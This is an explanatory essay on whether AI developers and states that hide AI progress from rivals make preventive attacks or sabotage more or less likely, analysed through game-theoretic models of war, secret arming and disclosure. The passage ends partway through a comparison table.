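# Hiding AI progress to avoid provoking rivals, and whether it makes conflict more or less likely

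## What could be hidden, from whom, and why a rival might act

A company or state conceals AI progress when it deliberately keeps outsiders from learning that its AI systems have become more capable, or by how much. It can do this by saying nothing, holding back a release, understating its results or, where a government runs the work, classifying it. Developers have many commercial reasons for such secrecy. Because of rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China, a developer may also hide a large gain for fear that news of it would provoke a rival into sabotaging or attacking its project.

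Some people expect the first state with artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, to gain a great and lasting lead in power. A rival government that shares this expectation has a reason to interfere while it still can. Hiding progress towards AGI might remove that reason. It might also backfire, because a rival that cannot see inside a programme may make a worst-case assumption, treating the programme as being as advanced and as hostile as the evidence permits. The open questions are whether developers would hide progress to avoid provoking a rival, and whether doing so would make an attack less likely.

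### Why a rival might attack an AI project

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, for example, the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's leaders if they had announced how good their forces were, and explaining how they meant to win might have made winning harder. Another reason is the commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

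The commitment problem bears most directly on AI. Suppose that state A has a modest chance of winning a war against state B today and will have a much better chance from next year onwards. A might gladly promise to respect B's interests, because a war now would hurt A too, but no court or police force can hold A to its word once it is stronger. B therefore compares a war today with all the years of living under whatever terms A will then be able to demand. In Fearon's model, B attacks if its expected loss of power is large enough relative to the damage it would suffer in the war, even when both sides agree on who is stronger. B doesn't have to expect an invasion to attack, because, as Fearon puts it, B fears the peace it will have to accept after A has grown stronger.

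A small or temporary advantage would not do this, and research on AI has reached a similar conclusion. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper linked to the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, puts the odds highest where leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Burdette and Demelash also found attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than attacks to prevent one. If they are right, a developer in second place that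 is quietly catching up may have more reason than the leader to fear an attack, and so more reason to hide its progress.

All of this depends on what leaders believe, and they may be mistaken. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers expect of it. In the same volume, Fearon doubts that AGI could give any state high confidence of disarming a nuclear power with well-deployed submarines and mobile launchers. A government that shared his doubt would have much less reason to attack. Mueller adds that China's leaders might have no interest in attacking. They might let American firms reach AGI first, spy on the results, and count on putting the technology to better use.

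Even states that want only safety can frighten one another. In this security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe, they respond in kind, and the first state ends up facing the danger it had tried to avoid. Concealment can have this effect because a government that hides an AI laboratory to protect it from bombing looks, from outside, much like a government preparing a surprise. Mueller lists concealing facilities among the ways to defend an AI programme and transparency among the ways to reassure a rival, and he accepts that a state cannot maximise both protection and reassurance. Clark sees a related difficulty in RAND's finding that the leaders who believe most strongly in AGI's power are the most likely to order an attack. Informing leaders about what AGI may do could therefore make an attack more likely, though most people would think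 it obviously right to inform them.

### Preventive action and the forms it could take

Preventive action is sabotage, a cyberattack, a blockade, a strike or a war meant to stop a rival before it grows stronger. Preemptive action responds to an attack that the actor thinks is imminent. Mueller distinguishes them by whether the attacker wants to strike first or merely to fight sooner rather than later, and he notes that a preemptive war may be legal while a preventive one usually is not. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced both to the same mechanism. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two. For example, the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state builds superintelligence, although a war to stop a rival from growing stronger is preventive in the sense used here.

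The distinction matters for concealment because different news triggers each kind of attack. Troop movements or missiles on alert suggest an imminent attack. A jump in an AI model's performance suggests future strength, so it could trigger a preventive attack even when the developer's country has made no hostile move.

Mueller lists the possible targets as laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors. An attacker could use missile strikes, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats or psychological warfare. These methods differ in how much they destroy and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, but an attacker might subtly corrupt a training run without being identified. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects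 to stay unidentified, though attacks small enough to deny may also achieve less. The absence of known attacks on AI projects is therefore good evidence against bombing but rather weak evidence against quiet sabotage.

Strategists already discuss such attacks openly, most prominently in the proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. According to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in its monitor of AI incidents, a September 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised military strikes on Chinese data centres as a way to stop China from reaching AGI first. A think tank's proposal is not government policy, but it does show that the developers' fear would have some basis.

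### Shock hazard

Shock hazard is the probability per unit of time that an event such as sabotage, a strike or a war interrupts AI development. If the monthly hazard is a constant h, the probability of at least one interruption in n months is

1 − (1 − h)^n

so that a hazard of 1 per cent a month, chosen only for illustration, gives about 21 per cent over two years.

Concealment would make the hazard change over time. Suppose that hiding a project halves the monthly hazard to 0.5 per cent for a year, but the rival then discovers the project and the hazard jumps to 3 per cent for the second year. The two-year probability is about 35 per cent, which leaves the developer worse off than under constant openness, despite the lower hazard in the first year. If the rival reacted mildly enough to the discovery, or the secret held for both years, the developer would be better off hiding the project.

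Some attacks on data centres have nothing to do with AI progress. In March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, knocking them offline and disrupting services including banking and payments, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Amazon said that two sites in the Emirates took direct hits and that a drone landing nearby damaged the site in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Iran did this as part of a wider war, not to stop an AI project. Mueller expects something similar if the United States and China fight over Taiwan, when either country might attack the other's AI sector to weaken or coerce its opponent. Hiding a model's capabilities offers little protection against such attacks, because concealment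 can affect only the risk of attacks meant to prevent a rival's AI progress.

The hazard also leaves out how much damage a shock does. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models the delay that strikes on computing sites would cause. It varies the share of a country's computing power destroyed, whether the attacker also hits the supply chain, whether the strikes continue, and whether the victim then pools its remaining computing power in its leading project. A rival that expected only a short delay would have less reason to strike, however much it knew about the target.

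### What a developer can hide, and how

The mildest form of concealment is delay. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Apollo Research, lists the few cases on public record. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, in late 2022 but didn't show it to the public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

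During such a delay, the developer can still use the model itself. Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the organisation that built it, before or without public release. It creates a capability gap, the difference between the best model a developer has internally and the best it has made public, measured in performance or in months. Just before the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's gap was at least six months. Stix and colleagues expect some future systems to be used only inside the company that built them. They cite Safe Superintelligence, which has announced that superintelligence will be its only product, so the systems it builds before then may stay hidden.

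Internal deployment suits anyone who wants to hide AI progress because it leaves few traces. When a company releases a model, users report on it, researchers and competitors analyse it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only internally produces none of this information, and that outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. They add that internal systems tend to change continuously, without numbered versions, so there may be no single event for an observer to notice. Internal versions can also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, including permission to launch training runs. A rival who extrapolates from tests of the public model is therefore likely to underestimate the internal one.

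A developer can go further and mislead, for example by publishing the scores of a weaker version or describing a large step as a routine improvement. A state can classify the whole project and bind staff by law to silence. Delay and understatement hide how advanced a capability is. Internal deployment can also hide how fast it is advancing, particularly if the models are speeding up the research that produces their successors. Only a classified project has much chance of hiding that the work exists or where it takes place. A model's purpose can be unclear even if nobody hides it. In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so a rival could know precisely what a model can do and still not know what it is for.

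It also matters who the progress is hidden from. A company may hide a model from the public and competitors while briefing its own government, or may hide it from its government too. Foreign intelligence services are harder to hide it from, since they can steal the information. Keeping the model secret from newspapers and regulators does nothing to prevent an attack if the one rival capable of attacking finds out about it.

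### Many motives, one silence

Secrecy about AI progress can have more ordinary explanations than fear of provoking a rival, the most obvious being the protection of trade secrets. Stix and colleagues argue that where the winner takes most of the market, a company gains by denying competitors access to its best systems, and that the most valuable use of such a system may be to automate the company's own research. They also suggest that companies might go quiet to "cool" the race, which sounds close to avoiding provocation, but they mean the race between firms.

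A developer may also hide a model to protect it from theft. A foreign state that breaks into the developer's network could copy its most advanced model, but would be less tempted to target one it had not heard of. Safety can also justify delay. Stix and colleagues attribute the long wait for Voice Engine to caution by OpenAI, which used the prototype for safety research. A developer may also want to avoid regulation. Kwon and Casper found that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would be enforced only when a developer releases a system externally, so a company could avoid the obligation by not releasing the model.

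Six months without a release is equally consistent with all of these motives, or with several at once, so an outside observer cannot treat the silence alone as evidence that a developer fears attack. The observer would need to look for behaviour that differs by motive. A company guarding trade secrets hides its methods but has good reason to advertise its results, which attract customers and capital. A company anxious not to alarm a foreign government would play down the results themselves. Mueller observes that AI companies have strong incentives to talk up AGI to encourage investment, which conflicts with any wish to look harmless.

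The motive for secrecy may not matter to a rival, though. A government that can't tell whether secrecy is commercial or hides a bid for dominance may assume the worst either way. Concealment could therefore raise or lower the risk of an attack even if no developer has ever hidden anything out of fear of being attacked.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show when hiding a gain makes an attack more or less likely, given stated assumptions about power, cost and information, but they can't show whether those assumptions hold for AI. The history of hidden weapons programmes, chiefly nuclear ones, provides real cases of governments deciding to conceal or to attack, although nuclear weapons differ from AI models in ways that limit the comparison. Past intelligence estimates show what governments believed about rivals' hidden capabilities and how far off those beliefs were.

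Expert assessments and war games about AI show how informed people reason about attacks with no clear precedent. The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence of whether developers hide gains, though the difficulty about motives just described applies here too. Evidence on what outsiders can detect, from power consumption to stolen files, puts a limit on how long concealment could last and how much a developer could prove to a rival if it decided to be open.

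## Formal models of hidden gains in power as a cause of war

### Why hidden strength can prevent a settlement

To support the claim that some settlement is normally better than fighting, Fearon imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Neither should accept less than $30 in a negotiation, but both do better than war under any split that gives each at least $31.

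Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage worth cA to A and cB to B. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B, so both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Hidden strength can make the range disappear. If each state felt certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could give both that much. Before the Russo-Japanese War, Russia's leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Rational leaders with the same information should agree about the odds, but in Fearon's account the incentive to misrepresent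 stops them from sharing what they know. If A demanded less whenever B claimed to be strong, B would make the claim whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing from it. A costly act such as mobilising troops is more believable, but it can raise the risk of war.

A state may also hide its strength because revealing it would make the state more vulnerable or spoil a first strike. Fearon thought it plausible that this kind of secrecy leads states to disagree about who is stronger, but he wrote in 1995 that nobody had yet worked out the theory. Several later models cover parts of it.

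Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that leaders have often found ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. During difficult negotiations in 1887, for example, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. If Lindsey is right, a state whose strength stays hidden has often chosen to hide it. An AI developer could likewise prove a capability by demonstrating it, but it would be much harder to prove that it had nothing better in reserve, which a worried rival would want to know.

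### When a visible shift in power leads to an attack

A developer that hides a gain to avoid an attack is assuming that the gain, if seen, would provoke one. Fearon's model of preventive war gives a condition for this. A and B now divide the same stakes again in every period. A would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in every later one. B pays a one-off cost cB if it fights. Both states multiply the value of each further period by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the more they care about the future. Because of the commitment problem, A will demand as much from the second period on as B would rather concede than fight over. The best it can do for B is to hand over everything in the first period. Even that isn't enough, and B attacks at once, if

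δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly B's coming loss of power, and the right side is the cost of war. The cost counts for so little because it has two opposing effects on B. It makes attacking now less attractive, but it also makes waiting less attractive, since A can demand more later because war is costly for B. For patient states, the two effects almost cancel.

In an example with δ = 0.9, the whole stream of stakes is worth 10, A's present chance of winning is 30 per cent, and the cost of war to B is 3. If A's chance will rise to 60 per cent, B gets 4 by fighting now and at most 1.9 by waiting, so it attacks. If A's chance will rise only to 35 per cent, waiting is worth up to 4.15, so B does not attack. B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 37 per cent. This threshold is so close to 30 per cent partly because A makes all the demands in this model and leaves B nothing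 beyond what it could get by fighting.

Powell lets the declining state make the offers instead, and assumes that war destroys a fraction d of the stakes for good. If both states are very patient, a rise of Δ in A's chance of winning leads B to attack when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, B will fight to stop a rise of more than about 11 percentage points. If it would destroy a third, the rise must exceed 50 points, and if it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough. A government that expected nuclear retaliation would expect at least that much destruction, so it would not fight however much AI progress it saw. Fearon doubted in 2025 that AGI would let any state disarm a nuclear power, which amounts to claiming that Δ is small.

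The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Powell's general condition for war is that power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, the part of the stakes left over once each state has what it could secure by fighting. A slow rise gives A time to compensate B for waiting. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the stakes, δ is again 0.9, and A's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 70 per cent. If the rise takes a single period, B gets 5.6 by fighting at once and at most 4.96 by waiting, so it attacks. If the rise is 10 points a period, A can concede everything for four periods, which makes waiting worth about 6.3 to B, so B has no reason to attack.

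Concealment can therefore do harm by making a gradual rise in power look like a jump. If a developer saves up several modest gains to unveil together, a rival that suspects this has received nothing in the meantime to make waiting worthwhile. Fearon mentions that, as an alternative to secrecy, the rising state could give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. In his model, it can have good reason to do so because this may prevent an attack.

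Learning more about a rival can make a government more willing to fight. In the 1930s Britain made increasingly large concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the east. Powell objects that the standard models in which missing information causes war cannot represent such a case, because in them full information always brings peace. By the same reasoning, a government that would otherwise have waited might attack if it learned exactly how far ahead its rival's AI was.

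### When the rival may not see the investment

In Fearon's preventive-war model and Powell's version of it, A's power grows whatever A does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. They show that if B can see the choice perfectly, there is no war, because A knows that B would attack, so it doesn't invest. If B might miss it, A is tempted to build the weapons in secret and reveal them once they are finished. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that A has invested.

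A small example with invented payoffs shows the logic. If A doesn't arm and B doesn't attack, A gets 40 and B gets 60. Arming takes 10 off A's payoff. If A arms and B doesn't attack, A gets 60 after that deduction and B gets 30. If B attacks before the weapons are ready, B gets 45 and A gets 20, or 10 if it was arming. When B can see whether A is arming, it attacks if A arms (45 is better than 30) and doesn't attack if A doesn't (60 is better than 45). A gets 10 if it arms and 40 if it doesn't, so it doesn't arm.

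Now suppose that B detects arming only 20 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If B attacked only when it detected arming, A would arm, because arming would give it an average payoff of 50. But if A always armed, B would attack even after seeing nothing. If B always attacked, A would not arm, to save the cost, and if A never armed, B would have no reason to attack. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, A arms 56 per cent of the time, and B attacks half of the time after seeing nothing. The table gives the results for other chances of detection.

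| Chance that B detects arming | A arms | B attacks after seeing nothing | Overall chance of attack | Chance that B attacks an unarmed A | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 26.7 |
| 20% | 56% | 50% | 56% | 22% | 30 |
| 30% | 59% | 33% | 45% | 14% | 33.3 |
| Over 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40 |

In half of the attacks that B launches on suspicion alone, A has not armed. B reasons correctly each time, but it cannot tell a state that has not armed from one that has armed in secret. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is usually suggested as a real-world example.

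The ability to hide also leaves A worse off. When B detects a fifth of arming, A gets 30 on average instead of 40. A cannot avoid this loss by promising not to arm, because B would have no reason to believe the promise. A developer in this position might well hide its gains even though its ability to hide them makes an attack more likely.

Once B has a more than 40 per cent chance of detecting secret arming, the arming is no longer worth the risk to A, and B can stop attacking on suspicion. In this example, however, there is peace only because A gives up the gain, and transparency does not protect a programme that goes ahead.

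Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, reached a related result for two states that begin with no secrets from each other. Each state buys arms before they bargain, and the outcome of a war would depend on what both have bought. Across a large class of such models, the states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about their strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Suppose state B were sure that state A had bought a certain arsenal, and made concessions to match. A could have saved the money and still received the concessions, so B would have no good reason to be sure. Meirowitz and Sartori use the result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of capabilities.

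### When the programme is known but its progress is not

Outsiders know that the leading AI companies are trying to build more capable models, but they may not know how far the companies have got. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model this kind of uncertainty. They note that in earlier models of secret arming, including a 2010 version of Debs and Monteiro's, the arming state gets only one try, so secrecy has no further use once its rival discovers the programme. In their own model, state B knows that state A is trying to acquire a new weapon, and A has some chance of succeeding in each period.

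B's decision then depends on the shift in power it expects. War is more likely if that shift would be large, probable and lasting. B may therefore attack when no shift would have followed, or do nothing before a large one. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about dropping an atomic bomb on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the Soviet bomb, which came three years later. Bas and Coe attribute his inaction partly to a mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union would need much longer. If so, ignorance of Soviet progress helped prevent a war.

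Bas and Coe assume that once one state has a technology, its rival is at least as likely to get it as before, and probably more likely, because the rival knows the technology is possible and may be able to steal it. A rival that expects to copy a new AI model within months has less reason to attack. Secrecy that prevents copying makes the developer's lead last longer, which gives the rival a stronger reason to attack if it finds out.

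The state that is ahead may be the one that attacks. In the Musket Wars of early nineteenth-century New Zealand, Maori tribes that had just acquired firearms tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none, and Bas and Coe argue that they did so for preventive reasons. Burdette and Demelash similarly find that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. But Bas and Coe also find that war can break out when neither side has the new technology, or when both do.

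*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models the timing of attacks. One state can invest in a nuclear programme, and the other observes its progress imperfectly. Unless the two agree on a deal, the observer waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. No war occurs in the model once the weapon exists.

The observer, B, waits because war is destructive and the programme may never get close to a weapon. In a simple example without bargaining, B receives 60 per period while A has no weapon, 30 once A has one, and 45 after a war, with δ at 0.9. B should wait one more period if the chance that A will finish in that period is below about 11 per cent, and attack if it is higher.

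Concealment distorts B's estimate of that chance. If the true figure is 20 per cent and B believes it is 5, A gets its weapon undisturbed, which Bas and Coe call surprise proliferation. If B believes the chance is 20 per cent when it is really 5, B launches what they call a "mistaken" preventive war. Hiding progress therefore protects A if B tends to underestimate what it can't see, but endangers A if B assumes the worst. Better monitoring would reduce both errors. It might also protect a programme in its early years, because an observer that expects plenty of warning can wait.

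### Looking weak in order to fight better

States also hide strength so that they will do better if war comes anyway. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) starts from China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. In Slantchev's reading, China wanted to stop the United States from unifying Korea on American terms, and a visible Chinese army might have done that. China instead moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea secretly, with orders to hide by day. American commanders, believing they faced about 70,000 at most, launched their offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

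In Slantchev's model, A knows whether it is strong or weak, and B doesn't. A makes a demand. If B refuses, it decides whether to buy extra forces before the war begins. These are worth their cost only against a strong opponent. Suppose the extra forces would cut a strong A's chance of winning from 80 to 50 per cent and a weak A's from 30 to 20, at a cost to B of a fifth of the stakes. B will buy them only if it thinks A is more likely than not to be strong. A strong A can make the modest demand a weak one would make. It then gets a poorer deal if B accepts, but it may face an unprepared enemy if B refuses.

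Slantchev shows that a strong state will sometimes hide its strength, so a state that doesn't show strength isn't necessarily weak. The strong state in his model wants surprise and isn't trying to avoid an attack, so its motive differs from that of a developer who fears provoking a rival. In both cases, though, strength can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. A state that hid an AI system useful for defence or retaliation would give up any deterrence the system might have provided.

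### How well the assumptions fit AI

Most of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker that bears the consequences of its own choices. Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. Powell describes wars that result from failed bargaining between factions inside a country and would not happen if the country acted as a single decision-maker.

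Private AI companies fit the assumption even less well. A company earns the revenue from a better model, while much of the damage from a war would fall on people who had no say in building the model. In the arming example, the threat of attack kept the peace because arming openly left the owner worse off than holding back. Suppose the project also brings its owner 35 in commercial income, which it keeps even after an attack. Going ahead is now worth at least 45 and holding back only 40, so the owner builds openly and B attacks. The company's government might prefer the company to stop, but the government would have to know about the project and be willing to intervene.

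The arming example also assumes that A knows what B would gain or lose by attacking. When Fearon drops the assumption that A knows B's costs, A's best demand carries some risk of war unless A's own costs are large. AI developers have little precedent for judging how a government would respond to a sudden gain. A developer might hide its progress from a rival that would never have attacked, or unknowingly announce a result that a foreign government would find intolerable.

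States may be just as uncertain about each other's intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which neither state knows whether their interests conflict. If the declining state adopts limited containment short of war, the rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. This evidence can be enough to avert preventive war even when the shift in power is large. War then occurs only if the declining state knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own. Limits on chip exports might serve as this kind of containment. If the model is right, a developer's country might be safer if it made its aims believable than if it hid its progress.

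Leaders don't always use information as well as the models require. Schub, in *Are You Certain?*, argues that leaders and their advisers often overstate how precise their information is, and that this can make war more likely. He finds the error most common when the people who run a country's diplomacy have no part in the estimates, or when its leaders have no combat experience. A government that felt sure about a hidden AI programme on thin evidence could be more dangerous than one that admitted it didn't know. *War Is in the Error Term* adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. The models can therefore show whether concealment raises or lowers the risk of war in given circumstances, but they can't predict whether a particular secret will lead to an attack.

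Unlike a nuclear programme, AI progress also has no clear end point. In Bas and Coe's later model, A is safe once it has the bomb, so it has to keep its secret only until then. An AI developer might have to hide one gain after another indefinitely, unless some system made its owner strong enough to deter or withstand an attack. By Powell's reasoning, gradual progress should make an attack less likely, but only if the rival can see that it is gradual.

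The arming example also assumed that an attack would succeed. Suppose that a failed attack leaves B with only 15. Even with proof that A is arming, B should attack only if it thinks the chance of success is better than even. A government might well doubt that an attack on an AI project would have such good odds, since the developer can store copies of a model elsewhere and surviving engineers can rebuild. The government would then have little reason to attack, so the developer would have little reason to hide its progress from it.

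Sabotage could be much less destructive than war, which makes a rival readier to act on suspicion. Suppose that successful sabotage leaves B with 54 and A with 36, or 26 if A has used resources to arm. B will then act if it sees a one-in-five chance that A is arming, and at that threshold four out of five of its attacks hit A when it has not armed. Sabotage is also a milder punishment and so deters less, which means that B must detect arming nearly 60 per cent of the time, instead of 40, before A gives it up. A secretive AI developer therefore has more reason to expect sabotage than bombing, and it may be sabotaged even if it has no gain to hide.

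## Formal models of what silence tells a rival

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state may attack on suspicion because a rival that has not armed cannot prove it. Some AI developers might be able to offer proof, for example by letting inspectors test their models. A rival could then draw conclusions when a developer offers none.

### Why a rival may treat silence as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of inference in separate 1981 papers about sellers who know more than buyers do about the quality of their goods. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and any seller can prove its quality for free but can't fake the proof. If buyers assumed that silent sellers offered average quality, 50, every seller above 50 would gain by proving its quality. The average among the silent would then be 25, so every seller above 25 would offer proof too. This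 process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to offer proof, and buyers assume the worst of anyone who is silent.

With AI the order is reversed, and the least advanced developers disclose first, because a rival fears the most advanced ones. Suppose developers are spread evenly from 0, for a harmless project, to 100, for one about to give its owner a decisive advantage. If the rival assumes that silent developers score 50 on average, those below 50 gain by proving their scores. The average among the rest is then 75, so those below 75 also offer proof, and this continues until the rival treats any silent developer as a 100. Under these conditions the rival is right to assume the worst about a silent developer, and even a developer at 90 gains by proving its score.

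Offering proof usually harms the developer in some way, however. Suppose that the harm a developer expects from the rival rises in proportion to the score the rival assigns to it, and that offering proof does as much harm as 20 extra points would. Developers below 60 then prove their scores and the others stay silent, so the rival assumes that a silent developer scores 80. A developer at exactly 60 fares the same either way, because proof adds the equivalent of 20 points to its 60 and silence leads the rival to assume 80. If proof does as much harm as 50 points or more, nobody offers it, and the rival learns nothing from silence. For an AI developer the harm could well be large, since inspectors might learn its trade secrets and a published result might attract thieves.

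Milgrom (2009), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers will test and report too much or too little when testing and reporting are costly. An AI developer could err in either direction, because it has no reason to consider how its own disclosure affects the suspicion others face.

Some claims are also impossible to prove. A seller can let buyers test a product, but no demonstration can prove that a developer has nothing better in reserve. Unravelling therefore works less well for AI than for goods in a shop, because the developers with the most to gain from proving their claims will find it hardest to do so.

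A rival should also conclude less from silence the more alternative explanations it knows of. Developers may be protecting trade secrets, for example, and Meirowitz and Sartori found that states gain by keeping each other uncertain about their strength.

People don't always treat silence as bad news, even when they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments get very little feedback on hidden AI programmes, so they might make the same mistake. An intelligence agency whose job is to look for threats might equally well be too suspicious of silence.

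### How the silence of others changes the inference

Suppose that a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign developer is hiding a decisive programme, and that it will attack if its estimate exceeds 30 per cent. A developer with such a programme always stays silent. Call a developer without one innocent, and let q be the share of innocent developers that stay silent. By Bayes' rule, the government's estimate after it meets silence should be

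0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8q)

If every innocent developer is silent, q is 1 and the estimate stays at 20 per cent, so the government does not attack. If only a quarter of them are silent, the estimate rises to 50 per cent and the government attacks.

| Innocent developers that stay silent | Government's estimate after silence | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | No |
| 75% | 25% | No |
| 50% | 33% | Yes |
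| 25% | 50% | Yes |
| 10% | 71% | Yes |

The estimate crosses the threshold when fewer than about 58 per cent of innocent developers stay silent. A silent developer can therefore become a target just because others have started to offer proof. A new reporting law or industry custom could have this effect. It would protect developers that comply but endanger innocent ones that can't comply or that value their trade secrets too highly to do so.

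Universal silence and widespread openness can each sustain themselves. While everyone is silent, nobody faces an attack, so nobody has a reason to prove their innocence. Once most innocent developers are open, staying silent risks an attack, and proving innocence is worthwhile even when it is burdensome. The same company could therefore reasonably stay silent in one industry and be open in another, depending on what other developers there do.

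The government may also compare a developer's silence with its past publishing. If the developer has always published its results, the government may expect it to continue unless it has something to hide. A sudden silence then resembles the case with a low q. Silence reveals less when the developer has never published much.

When disclosures can be faked, silence is less suspicious and openness is less reassuring. Suppose a government starts with an estimate of 20 per cent that a developer has a decisive programme. Three-quarters of innocent developers disclose, and half of those with a decisive programme manage to pass off a false disclosure. The false disclosures lower the government's estimate after silence from 50 to 33 per cent, still enough for an attack, and raise its estimate after a disclosure from zero to 14 per cent. This government could accept 14 per cent, but one that started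 out more suspicious might not accept its own estimate after a disclosure.

The starting estimate alone can also decide whether the government attacks. If it starts at 35 per cent, the government will attack even when every developer is silent, and only proof can prevent this. Concealment works best against a rival that wasn't very worried to begin with.

### When doubt protects

In the models so far, the rival attacks because it fears the other state's strength. Some attackers look for weakness instead, and a weak state may be safer from them if they can't be sure it is weak. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but refused to remove outsiders' doubts because he thought that would embolden his enemies. This strategy is sometimes called "deterrence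 by doubt".

In one model, a small state can pay to try to build advanced weapons, but may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power, which can't otherwise see whether the small state is armed, decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack, a hawk, who will attack even an armed state, or an opportunist, who will attack only if he thinks the small state is probably unarmed. The small state doesn't know which kind of leader it faces.

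The logic of unravelling implies that an armed state should admit inspectors to deter opportunists, so a refusal would reveal weakness. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, this reasoning can fail because there is a small chance that the small state's leader is "crazy" and might share the weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but can't tell whether the leader is crazy. If states normally refuse inspections, the big power may take a display of weapons as a sign of a crazy leader and attack. Armed and unarmed states then both prefer to stay silent. The model also has an equilibrium in which the small state always reveals whether it is armed.

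The big power can't promise to leave an unarmed state alone, so the small state always tries to arm if it expects to have to reveal whether it succeeded. If it can hide whether it is armed, the big power's doubt gives it some protection, and it may try less often. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that ambiguity can leave both states better off, contrary to the usual argument for arms inspections. This holds only when weapons are moderately expensive. If they are cheap enough, the small state always tries to arm anyway, and if they are very expensive, it won't try even under full disclosure.

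Fewer weapons don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. In an invented example that meets the model's conditions, half of the big power's possible leaders are doves, 13 per cent are hawks and the rest are opportunists, and half of all attempts to arm succeed.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
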